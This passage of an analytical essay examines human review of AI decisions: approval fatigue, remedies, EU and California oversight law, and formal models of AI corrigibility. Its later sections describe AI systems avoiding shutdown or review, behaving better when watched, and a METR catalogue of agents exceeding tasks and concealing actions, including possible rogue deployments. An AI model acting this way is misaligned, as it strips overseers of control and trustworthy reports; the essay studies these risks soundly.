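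Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor who is used to seeing a box around each polyp may look less carefully when the AI is off. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it would be just as bad for the patient being examined.

The study also concerns doctors who used AI in their own work, so it applies only indirectly to people who review an AI's decisions. Reviewers might lose skill faster because they do less of the work themselves. An official who only approves finished decisions may never again work through a case from the beginning, whereas a radiologist who uses AI still reads every scan.

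### Software agents that ask for permission

Many people now do this kind of reviewing at work without thinking of it as oversight. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, often stop to ask permission to run a command or change a file. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users who repeatedly answer such requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

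Mitchell and colleagues summarize their broader claim as "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue her own goal, keep track of the agent's plan and judge whether each step is safe. The agent produces text faster than she can read it, so she starts to rely on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, may assume that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time, she does less of the work that taught her to recognize a bad step.

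They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever is short and confident, training could favor agents that present oversimplified plans confidently, which would make errors even harder to notice. They don't claim to have measured this effect.

Their evidence for the broader claim is indirect, since much of it concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who oversee an AI. They acknowledge the objection that users will adapt, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that users can't learn. A programmer who has lost a day's work to a careless approval might well become more careful about similar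 commands.

Approval rates can't settle the question either, because a careful user may also approve almost everything. If an agent makes 100 requests a day and two are harmful, a user who catches both approves 98 percent, and one who checks nothing approves 100 percent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also tracking how long users take. If someone spends no more time on complicated requests than on simple ones, or gets faster while approving just as often, she may have stopped reading them.

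The easiest response is probably to ask the user for approval less often. Mitchell and colleagues propose deciding in advance what an agent may do alone, and showing related changes together at the end of a unit of work. Both would save the user time, but they are forms of selective review, so they depend on the designer's ability to predict which actions are dangerous.

### Remedies for inattentive review

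A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested one remedy under conditions much like those in Qazi and colleagues' experiment. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a colored traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation. The rating was an average from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

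A physician can read a traffic-light rating in seconds, but this remedy may not have made anyone more attentive. The three models' ratings gave physicians new evidence about which recommendations were wrong, and a hospital could use the same ratings to decide which cases need a physician at all. The remedy would also fail when all of the models make the same mistake.

The evidence for having reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's answer is mixed. People in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled gave their own answer first, and when the AI disagreed, they mostly kept their answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first scored slightly lower than those who consulted the AI from the start. Judging first probably protects people from wrong advice but makes them slower to accept right advice. It also takes more work than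 any other remedy, because the reviewer has to do the whole job herself in every case. Using it on only a random sample of cases would take much less work.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend practice without AI to preserve skill, but the Polish study gives some reason to doubt that it works. The endoscopists there were already doing some colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate in those fell. More practice, or practice with feedback on what they missed, might have worked better. An hour of practice a week would take up 2.5 percent of a 40-hour week. Patients whose doctors practice on them also go without the AI's help, so old cases with known answers would be safer where the work allows it.

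Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors among an AI's outputs to see whether reviewers catch them. This is the most practical way to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything. A judge who catches half of the program's errors would miss 10 planted errors in a row only about once in 1,000 tries. At 12 cases an hour, reviewing those 10 takes 50 minutes. If the program is right 95 percent of the time, she would need nearly 17 hours to come across 10 real errors, and the court would have to know which outputs were wrong. The planted errors must look like real ones, and someone has to make sure they never take effect.

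Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, but that is less certain. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study spent longer on each résumé when they knew the AI was often wrong, which suggests that people look harder when they expect errors. But they also seem to have overridden more of its correct recommendations. A court that plants errors should therefore also measure how often judges override correct recommendations, because the planted errors could make judges more suspicious without making them more accurate.

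Requiring written reasons can delay decisions by much more than the time it takes to write them. Suppose a written reason adds one minute to a five-minute review. The reviewer can then handle 10 cases an hour instead of 12. If nine cases arrive each hour, the queue formula implies that the average time from arrival to decision rises from 20 minutes to an hour. Asking for reasons only when a reviewer overrides the AI would take less time, but it would make agreeing easier than overriding, and so encourage the habit the rule should discourage. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions would avoid this. For high-stakes moments, Mitchell and colleagues suggest requiring the reviewer to say what evidence would change her mind, but they don't report a test of whether this improves her decisions.

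They also propose rotation, in which people move between reviewing and other tasks, and again base the proposal on research about fatigue. Rotation takes little time from any one case, but the organization needs several qualified reviewers, and each must catch up on cases that a colleague started.

Reviewers are also unlikely to keep checking carefully if they think the work is pointless. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline grades. The workshops explored how participants experienced the task, so they don't show whether these approaches catch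 more errors.

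## What the law requires of human reviewers, and reasons for review other than accuracy

Many people check an AI's decisions because a law requires it. Some of these laws are meant to reduce errors, so evidence that overrides make decisions worse counts against them. Others are meant to give people an explanation, a hearing or someone to hold responsible, which could justify human review even if it made decisions less accurate.

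### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. This would normally cover a program that refuses loans by itself. The restriction doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. In the contract and consent cases, people can still give their side, contest the decision and insist that a human get involved. A law that authorizes automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

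A company could try to avoid the rule by paying someone to approve whatever the program recommends. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a person's involvement therefore counts only if it is more than a token gesture and she has the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap by holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA declined to give details and argued that the banks made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, though, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

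A loan officer who knows that an AI's score is better than her own judgment should nearly always follow it. Under the ruling, however, the more consistently she does so, the stronger the case for treating the decision as automated, even if disagreeing more often would make her results worse.

When a human is involved in a decision, people can still see and correct the data a company holds about them, and the SCHUFA ruling extends Article 22 to some decisions that a person formally makes. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) therefore go too far in *Humanwashing* when they worry that such decisions have no GDPR protection at all. But Article 22 gives companies a reason to advertise a human in the loop without explaining what she does. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing.

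### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many programs for hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to stop the system, decide not to use it in a particular situation, and disregard, override or reverse its output.

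Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The oversight it requires depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context, so for some systems it may be enough for a person to monitor the system and be able to intervene. Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, has a stricter rule. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt some police and border uses. Two reviewers who would each accept 20 percent of false matches would both accept only 4 percent if their mistakes were independent, but 20 percent if the same lookalikes always fooled both.

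The duty on automation bias assumes that people who know about the bias can resist it. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, even AI-trained physicians scored worse when the advice was wrong, which gives reason to doubt that assumption. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Hallsworth's complaint in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that the Act doesn't address whether reviewers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job is therefore wrong about skills. But neither Article 26 nor the article on automation bias limits how many cases a reviewer handles, or requires anyone to measure how many errors she catches and how many correct decisions she reverses.

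These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as benefits decisions, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

### California's rule on firing

California has a narrower law for the workplace. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. Under the final text (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't, or concludes that the system's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision. The employer must also notify the worker that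 it relied primarily on the system, and the worker can ask for a description of the data the system used.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example where this would help. A program scanning timecards flags an employee for chronic absenteeism, but the reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that he is on protected leave. The leave is a plain fact that settles the question, much like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

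But the law doesn't require the reviewer to look in the file. She may corroborate the decision with the same data the system used. If a faulty time clock recorded the absences, a reviewer who checks the flag against the clock's records will confirm the error. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* describes the law as requiring other evidence, such as performance reviews, but the statute only permits it.

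The review requirement covers only decisions that hurt the worker. A correct override prevents an unfair dismissal, while a false one lets someone keep a job that the employer had good reason to end. Anyone who thinks unfair dismissals are much worse could support the law even if reviewers made more false overrides than correct ones.

National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes that the statute doesn't define "primarily relies", so courts will probably have to define it. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to discipline or fire a worker, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a broader bill that also covered hiring and promotion. According to HR Dive, he objected that it imposed notification requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous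 tools".

### Green's case against oversight mandates

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology-policy scholar Ben Green examined about forty policies of this kind. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" (quoted by Wilson and colleagues), because the promise of oversight helps agencies defend algorithms they otherwise couldn't. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency can blame the official who failed to correct it.

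Green and Nielsen both doubt reviewers' ability. Nielsen would often remove the reviewer because the AI is good enough alone, but Green would hold back the algorithm because reviewers can't be relied on to correct it when it performs badly.

He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that its planned oversight works. He would then let the public review and approve both the justification and the evidence before the agency adopts the algorithm. A benefits office could gather the evidence by having officials review old cases with known answers, including some the program got wrong, and measuring how often they catch its errors and how often they override it when it is right.

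One argument for human review is that even imperfect reviewers can prevent a disaster. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment-benefit fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, then began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't reply. An audit found that 93 percent of the accusations nobody had reviewed were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those someone had reviewed.

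Those figures probably exaggerate what the reviewers achieved. Suppose the system makes 1,000 accusations, of which 930 are false. To bring the share of false accusations down to 44 percent, reviewers would have to throw out at least 875 of the 930, or 94 percent, even if they kept every true one. That would be remarkably accurate, so the agency may well have sent them a different mix of cases. Green could also answer that an agency required to justify its system in advance would never have launched this one.

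Crootof and colleagues agree that lawmakers often add people to automated decisions carelessly, assuming that a person will supply whatever the algorithm lacks without considering how the two affect each other. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". But they think lawmakers can do better by regulating the whole system, including its displays, training and staffing, as American rules already do for railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They acknowledge that failures in these fields can kill people, and that such expensive regulation may not be worthwhile elsewhere.

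Waiting for evidence, as Green proposes, can also harm people. Officials who decide without an algorithm make mistakes too, and an agency that keeps a slow and inaccurate paper process while it collects evidence continues to harm claimants. A staged trial like Utah's, with full review at first and less later, can produce some of the evidence while the system is in use. However, it exposes people to the system before anyone knows whether the oversight works, which is what Green wants to prevent.

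### Nine roles for a person in the loop

A test of whether oversight works requires some idea of what it is for. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop can have, and only some of them concern accuracy. They argue that lawmakers should state which role they have in mind, because that determines what the person needs to be able to do. An error corrector must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision needs to understand how the system reached it but doesn't need the power to change it. Someone who is there only to take the blame may need no power at all. Their descriptions suggest similar answers for the other roles:

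| Role | What the person is there for | Does she need power over the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors, bias and results that don't suit the case | Yes |
| Resilience | To take over or shut the system down when it fails | Power over the system, but not over each case |
| Justificatory | To give reasons | No, but she needs to understand the decision |
| Dignitary | To treat the affected person with respect | Disputed |
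| Accountability | To answer for the result | Yes, if the blame is to be fair |
| Stand-in | To show that someone has done something about the risks | No |
| Friction | To slow the process down | No |
| "Warm body" | To keep a job | No |
| Interface | To help people deal with the system | No |

The corrective role includes more than fixing wrong predictions. Crootof and colleagues describe a program that estimates a treatment's risk by assuming that a blood transfusion will be available. If the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, the doctor should adjust the estimate. This is an ordinary case of a doctor having information the program lacks, so the adjustment should improve the result by the patient's own standards.

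### Reasons, respect and delay

When an official refuses people something, they often want to know why, whether or not the decision was right. The reasons help them decide whether to accept the decision or challenge it. An official who can't override the program can still give reasons, but they have to be the real ones. If she can't tell how the program reached its answer, she can only invent a plausible explanation.

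The law can require an explanation without requiring a reviewer. In a 2025 case, a phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract of about €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how an automated system used their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. But an explanation that reveals a mistake is little help if nobody can correct it, so explanations work best with a right of appeal.

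A person's involvement may also make a decision more acceptable to the public. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Waldman in which people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data had a much larger effect. This supports the case for human review, but it also supports Green's suspicion, because the person might make a decision look legitimate without making it any better.

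Dignity is harder to assess as a reason for review. Its supporters argue that an automated decision on a serious matter treats someone as a set of data instead of a person. In the strong version of the argument, human involvement is respectful in itself, whatever the human does. In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, it is respectful because the human does something for the person affected, such as considering unusual circumstances or listening to an objection. The weaker version seems right, because a claimant may feel more insulted by an official who listened but could never have changed the outcome than by a machine.

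Some decisions, such as whether to shoot down an incoming missile, raise no question of dignity. In criminal sentencing, by contrast, Crootof and colleagues think dignity and justification might be good enough reasons to keep a judge central even if an algorithm could predict reoffending more accurately, which they consider "an immense if".

But dignity isn't clearly a reason for the kind of review that most laws require. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that people debating oversight focus on the judge, physician or caseworker who uses the AI, and neglect whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and influence it. An appeal to someone with real authority helps a claimant do these things, even though it comes after the AI's decision, whereas a reviewer approving a refusal in a back office does not.

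When human review is meant to add friction, the delay it causes, usually a drawback, is a benefit. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could reduce the risks of high-frequency trading, in which computers trade far faster than people can follow, by requiring a person to approve each trade. A compulsory pause could provide the same delay with less work for reviewers. If an agency had to wait two weeks before stopping a benefit, the claimant would have time to object, and a reviewer would need to read the file only if the claimant objected.

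Human review can also serve to protect the reviewer's job. Crootof and colleagues see this motive in the American Medical Association's preference for "augmented intelligence", although they also discuss the view that meaningful work is worth preserving for its own sake. They object mainly to disguising job protection as error correction. If everyone pretends that the reviewer is there to catch mistakes, nobody considers whether a better algorithm would catch more, or whether she is adding errors of her own. Hallsworth suggests that professionals who resent an AI for taking over the interesting part of their work may also reject its output out of boredom or ill will. An employer could preserve jobs by giving staff different work, so protecting jobs doesn't require letting reviewers override the AI either.

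### Blame without control

The gap between responsibility and power does the most harm when a reviewer's role is to be accountable for the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who is held responsible for a system they have little power over a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought and deployed it.

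Crootof and colleagues illustrate this with the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer steering control without realizing it. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong one. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

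Crootof and colleagues think it can be fair to hold a reviewer responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. An AI that is usually right makes that standard hard to meet, even for a conscientious reviewer. Suppose a doctor reviews 5,000 AI results a year, 1 percent of them are wrong, and she catches half of the errors. She will approve 25 wrong results a year. If a court holds her alone responsible for each of them, the company that built the AI has little financial reason to prevent such errors.

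The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI's output before anyone acts on it. In *Clinician in the loop*, published in the *BMJ* in May 2026, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this recommendation is already shifting responsibility for the AI's safety from developers to doctors, who have little time or attention to spare and often can't see how the AI reached its conclusion.

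In one example, an endocrinologist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's assessment, the patient may have unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right.

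The endocrinologist is like the judge who fears blame in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Holding her responsible for the result can discourage her from overriding the AI when that would improve the result, so accountability can conflict with error correction.

Laws could increase this pressure if they require a professional's judgment without changing who is liable. PYMNTS reports that another new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace the judgment of a licensed professional. This protects doctors' authority but doesn't by itself give them the time or information to use it well.

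A doctor should still bear some responsibility, because she sometimes has information that the AI lacks. With blood tests, the laboratory is already responsible for the accuracy of its equipment, and the doctor is responsible for noticing that a result belongs to another patient. Courts could similarly hold developers and hospitals liable for errors that a competent doctor couldn't reasonably have caught, and hold the doctor liable for ignoring facts available to her. Injured patients would then have someone to sue even when no person had reviewed the decision, so accountability doesn't always require human review.

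### A refused welfare benefit

Accuracy and a right to be heard can conflict, as in claims for a disability benefit. Suppose an AI program refuses 1,000 claims, of which 950 don't meet the legal conditions and 50 do. The agency could let these refusals stand or have an official review every file. If the official catches half of the wrong refusals and reverses one in 20 of the correct ones, she corrects 25 errors and introduces 47.5.

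The agency could instead offer a hearing to anyone who asks. Suppose 200 claimants ask, including 30 of the 50 whom the program wrongly refused. The other 20 may be too ill or discouraged to appeal. The official who hears their cases reverses half of the 30 wrong refusals, which corrects 15 errors. But she finds it harder to say no in person, so she also reverses one in 10 of the 170 correct refusals, which introduces 17 new errors.

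| Arrangement | Wrongly refused | Wrongly paid | Total errors | Claimants heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Official reviews every file | 25 | 47.5 | 72.5 | 0 |
| Hearing on request | 35 | 17 | 52 | 200 |

If both kinds of error matter equally, the program does best alone, and the hearings add two errors. That increase seems fairly small given that the hearings let 200 people put their case to someone who can change the result. Reviewing every file takes five times as many reviews as there are hearings, adds 22.5 errors, and gives nobody a chance to speak. Yet it comes closest to what people usually mean by a human in the loop. In the EU, if every file were genuinely reviewed, the decisions would also no longer be fully automated, so Article 22's safeguards wouldn't apply.

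But the two errors probably don't matter equally. A wrong refusal can leave a disabled person without money for rent, while a wrong payment costs the taxpayer. If a wrong refusal is at least 1.2 times as bad as a wrong payment, hearings do better than the program alone. If it is more than about three times as bad, reviewing every file does best, not counting the officials' time. The conflict between accuracy and a hearing can therefore disappear once the agency weights each error by the harm it does.

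A claimant whose case is hopeless may still have reason to want a hearing. Suppose a benefit is only for people with savings below a legal limit, and her savings are well above it. The program is right to refuse her, so a hearing can't make the decision more accurate. She may still want someone to explain the limit, tell her about other help and record her objection that the savings are for a wheelchair. An adviser could do all of this without the power to override the decision, and a legislature might change the limit if enough claimants raised the same objection.

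When a claimant disputes the facts, the agency could let the official change the program's inputs but not its result. If a claimant shows that the savings belong to her sister, the official corrects the record and runs the program again. This would stop the official from granting the benefit out of sympathy while still letting the claimant change the outcome with evidence. It would fail when the record is correct but the program can't account for a relevant fact, such as a court order freezing the claimant's savings. In such cases, someone needs the authority to override the program, even though they may sometimes use it wrongly.

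## When the AI may not share the reviewer's aims

A benefits program that can't account for a frozen bank account makes mistakes because it lacks a fact. An AI could also have all the facts and still give bad advice because its goal differs from the reviewer's. Premise 4 of the argument against review assumes this doesn't happen.

### What a good record can show

Suppose a company trains two bail programs. It rewards the first when defendants return to court and the second when judges accept its recommendations. In the test cases, judges accept sound recommendations, so both programs give the same advice and are right 95 percent of the time. They would differ only where a bad recommendation looks better to a judge than a good one. A court with only the test results couldn't tell which program it had bought.

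The record still shows that following either program has worked well so far, and it rules out any goal that would have produced much worse advice in those cases. It is much weaker evidence about cases unlike the ones in the test.

A program with the right goal can also fail when conditions change. For example, if the court starts sending text-message reminders, an old address may no longer predict a missed court date. The court can find such failures by checking a random sample of recent cases, because the program makes the same mistakes whether or not anyone checks. Sampling is less reliable if an AI can recognize when people are checking and behaves better then. A sample with no mistakes would then be evidence only about cases the AI expected someone to check.

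### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that whether an AI that shares a person's goal will accept her corrections depends on how often she is wrong. In its model, a robot considers an action whose value to a person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only an estimate. The robot can act at once, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

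If the person always decides correctly, the robot never loses by waiting. She allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the result is the larger of U and 0. Waiting is strictly better than the alternatives if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Acting without asking is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. If the robot asks someone who makes the wrong choice with probability e, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Asking is then worth

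0.9(1 − e) − 0.1e = 0.9 − e

so it pays only if e is below 0.1. Asking someone who errs 5 percent of the time is worth 0.85, while asking someone who errs 20 percent of the time is worth 0.7. This is the crossover formula from the robot's side, with an error-catching rate of 1 − e and a false-override rate of e.

The more confident the robot is, the more accurate the person has to be. A robot that is 99 percent sure the action is good should ask only someone who errs less than 1 percent of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that if the person can make mistakes, an AI leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

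Higher stakes make asking more worthwhile. If the bad outcome is worth −5 instead of −1, acting at once is worth 0.4 and asking is worth 0.9 − 1.4e, so it is better to ask anyone who errs less than about 36 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their formula, someone who errs 12 percent of the time when one unit is at stake errs only about once in 22,000 times when five units are. That seems too optimistic about people who review complicated advice, since a doctor may approve a dangerous treatment because nothing about it looks dangerous.

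Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people shouldn't be able to turn an AI off, such as an unaccompanied toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car. An overconfident AI is hard to correct, but they also warn designers against making an AI more uncertain than the evidence justifies, because that would make it ineffective.

Their result depends on the person's decision being the robot's only source of information about U. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore describes deference in the game as dependent on how the AI gets its information.

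The person in the game also knows everything the robot knows, which is unlikely with a highly capable AI. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) dropped that assumption and found that an AI helping a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Suppose a bail program has confirmed that a defendant now lives next to the courthouse, but the judge doesn't know this and would jail him. If the program can't tell her, it serves her goal better by releasing him without asking. Letting the two communicate never lowers the best average result they can achieve, but limited communication can make the AI defer less often.

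In both versions of the game, the AI's only goal is the person's benefit, so premise 4 is true by assumption. Even then, the AI sometimes has good reason to avoid review, and an AI with a different goal could also have reason to avoid it. So if an AI advises a hospital to stop reviewing its recommendations, that advice is weak evidence about whether the AI shares the hospital's goals.

### Obeying people or inferring what they want

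*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to a series of orders. It compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses past orders to estimate what the person cares about, then does whatever best fits the estimate. If the second robot has a correct model of the person and combines the evidence properly, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one. It does better if the person sometimes gives the wrong order, because the obedient robot carries out every mistaken order.

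The advantage is eventually larger with a person who makes more mistakes. But the robot takes longer to learn from her, because her orders are less reliable evidence of what she wants.

Suppose a program books flights for a woman and has learned from her earlier trips how she weighs price against travel time. One day she orders a flight that is both slower and more expensive than another, and the program books the other one instead. If her order was a mistake, she will be glad of the change. But she may have chosen the slower flight because it stops in the city where her father lives. If the program's model includes only price and time, it will treat every such order as a mistake, and an obedient program would serve her better.

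Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with 10 possible actions and 10 features that the person might care about. When the robot's model left out some of them, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot disobeyed less and still outperformed the one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

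The paper also tests a way for the robot to detect that features are missing from its model. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain them. If the model often can't, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results when features were missing and did no harm in the long run when none were.

Milli and colleagues conclude that AI should eventually decide for itself when to obey, but that designers should make it err toward obedience until then. A human in the loop enforces obedience whether or not the AI's model is right. This protects the woman's visits to her father, but it also leaves her booking mistakes uncorrected.

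### When the error is in the AI's own reasoning

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that designers shouldn't rely on an AI's uncertainty about people's wishes to make it safe to correct, because the part of the AI that is supposed to make it accept correction may itself contain a mistake.

In Carey's example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. In 10 percent of cases, a programmer has entered a plus sign instead of a minus, so the AI values the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty AI then takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The fault and the −50 outcome coincide in 5 percent of cases, which produces a loss of 2.5 when averaged over all cases. No outcome is worth more than 2, so gains elsewhere can't offset this loss, and the human would be better off without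 the AI.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help. The faulty AI can recognize the command, but it calculates that ignoring it is worth at least 2, while shutting down is worth nothing. The reassuring result in the off-switch game doesn't apply because the AI is uncertain about the human's preferences but not about its own programming, so no command from the human can reveal the wrong sign.

Carey then considers an AI whose designers have forced it to obey shutdown commands. The human can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it starts the risky one. She gains 1 when the AI works and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9. But she loses this protection if the faulty AI can avoid the situations where the shutdown button works. Designers could try to prevent that by rewarding the AI for shutting down, but with a large reward even a working AI would switch itself off. If the reward only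 made up for what the AI expected to lose by shutting down, even a small benefit from avoiding the button could lead the AI to avoid it.

Carey also found a weakness in the trial period that Milli and colleagues propose. Suppose an AI can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one when it acts on its own. While it obeys the human, it seems to predict her orders perfectly, so it passes the trial and then starts doing harm.

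Carey recommends that the ability to shut an AI down depend on a small, simple module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system has serious errors. The AI must also have no incentive to remove the module. A later proof in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports keeping safety separate from the main task. It shows that no single reward for an AI to maximize can guarantee all five standard criteria for accepting correction. The paper proposes separate safety goals that take priority over the task.

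These criticisms are a reason to have a check that works even when the AI's reasoning is wrong. A human reviewer can provide one, as child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did when faulty software miscalculated risk scores, but only if she can recognize the problem without relying on the AI's account of it.

### Rare recommendations that do enormous harm

A reviewer who slightly worsens ordinary decisions may still be worth having if she sometimes prevents a disaster. Suppose review loses 2 percent of the value of each decision, through false overrides and the time she spends. Suppose also that a few of the AI's recommendations are harmful in a way that is hard to see, and that following one loses as much value as 1,000 ordinary decisions produce.

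If the reviewer catches one in ten of these recommendations, each one the AI makes gives her an average benefit of 100 decisions' worth. Review then pays off if more than one recommendation in 5,000 is harmful, since 100 / 5,000 = 0.02. The threshold depends on how many she can catch:

| Harmful recommendations she catches | Review pays off if harmful recommendations are more common than |
|---|---|
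| 50% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 500 |
| None | Never pays off |

An ordinary accuracy test can't show that harmful recommendations are rare enough to drop review. Even testers who could recognize every harmful recommendation would need to check about 15,000 recommendations without finding a harmful one to be fairly confident that the rate was below one in 5,000. If they caught only one in ten, they would need to check 150,000, which would take one person about six years of full-time work at 12 an hour. The result would also apply only to conditions like those in the test, and only if the AI behaved the same way when nobody was testing it.

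This calculation can justify almost any amount of review if the assumed disaster is large enough. If a harmful recommendation did a million decisions' worth of damage, a reviewer who caught one in ten would be worth having even if only one recommendation in five million were harmful. An organization that uses this argument should therefore be able to describe the disaster and explain how the AI could cause it. A program that books flights has few ways to do a thousand bookings' worth of damage, but an AI agent with access to a hospital's drug orders or a company's servers has many.

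The calculation also gives a reason to want more than a weak reviewer. If one in 5,000 recommendations is harmful, those recommendations destroy a fifth of the value of all decisions, and a reviewer who catches one in ten of them prevents only a tenth of that loss. An organization that believes the rate is high enough to justify her work should look for a much better safeguard or reconsider using the AI.

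### Evidence that AI systems depart from their users' aims

Nobody knows how often AI systems make harmful recommendations of this kind, but there is now good evidence that some AI agents act against their users' intentions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately did so. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. In five, its deception could have fooled the user even on closer review.

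The catalogue doesn't show how often such incidents happen, because METR chose 18 of the cases from its own tests because they were interesting and took most of the others from public reports. METR also can't rule out much worse incidents that companies didn't notice or disclose.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. It thought the agents couldn't yet have made one very hard to shut down. The assessment was less independent than a compulsory inspection because the companies could have left it silently and could redact private information.

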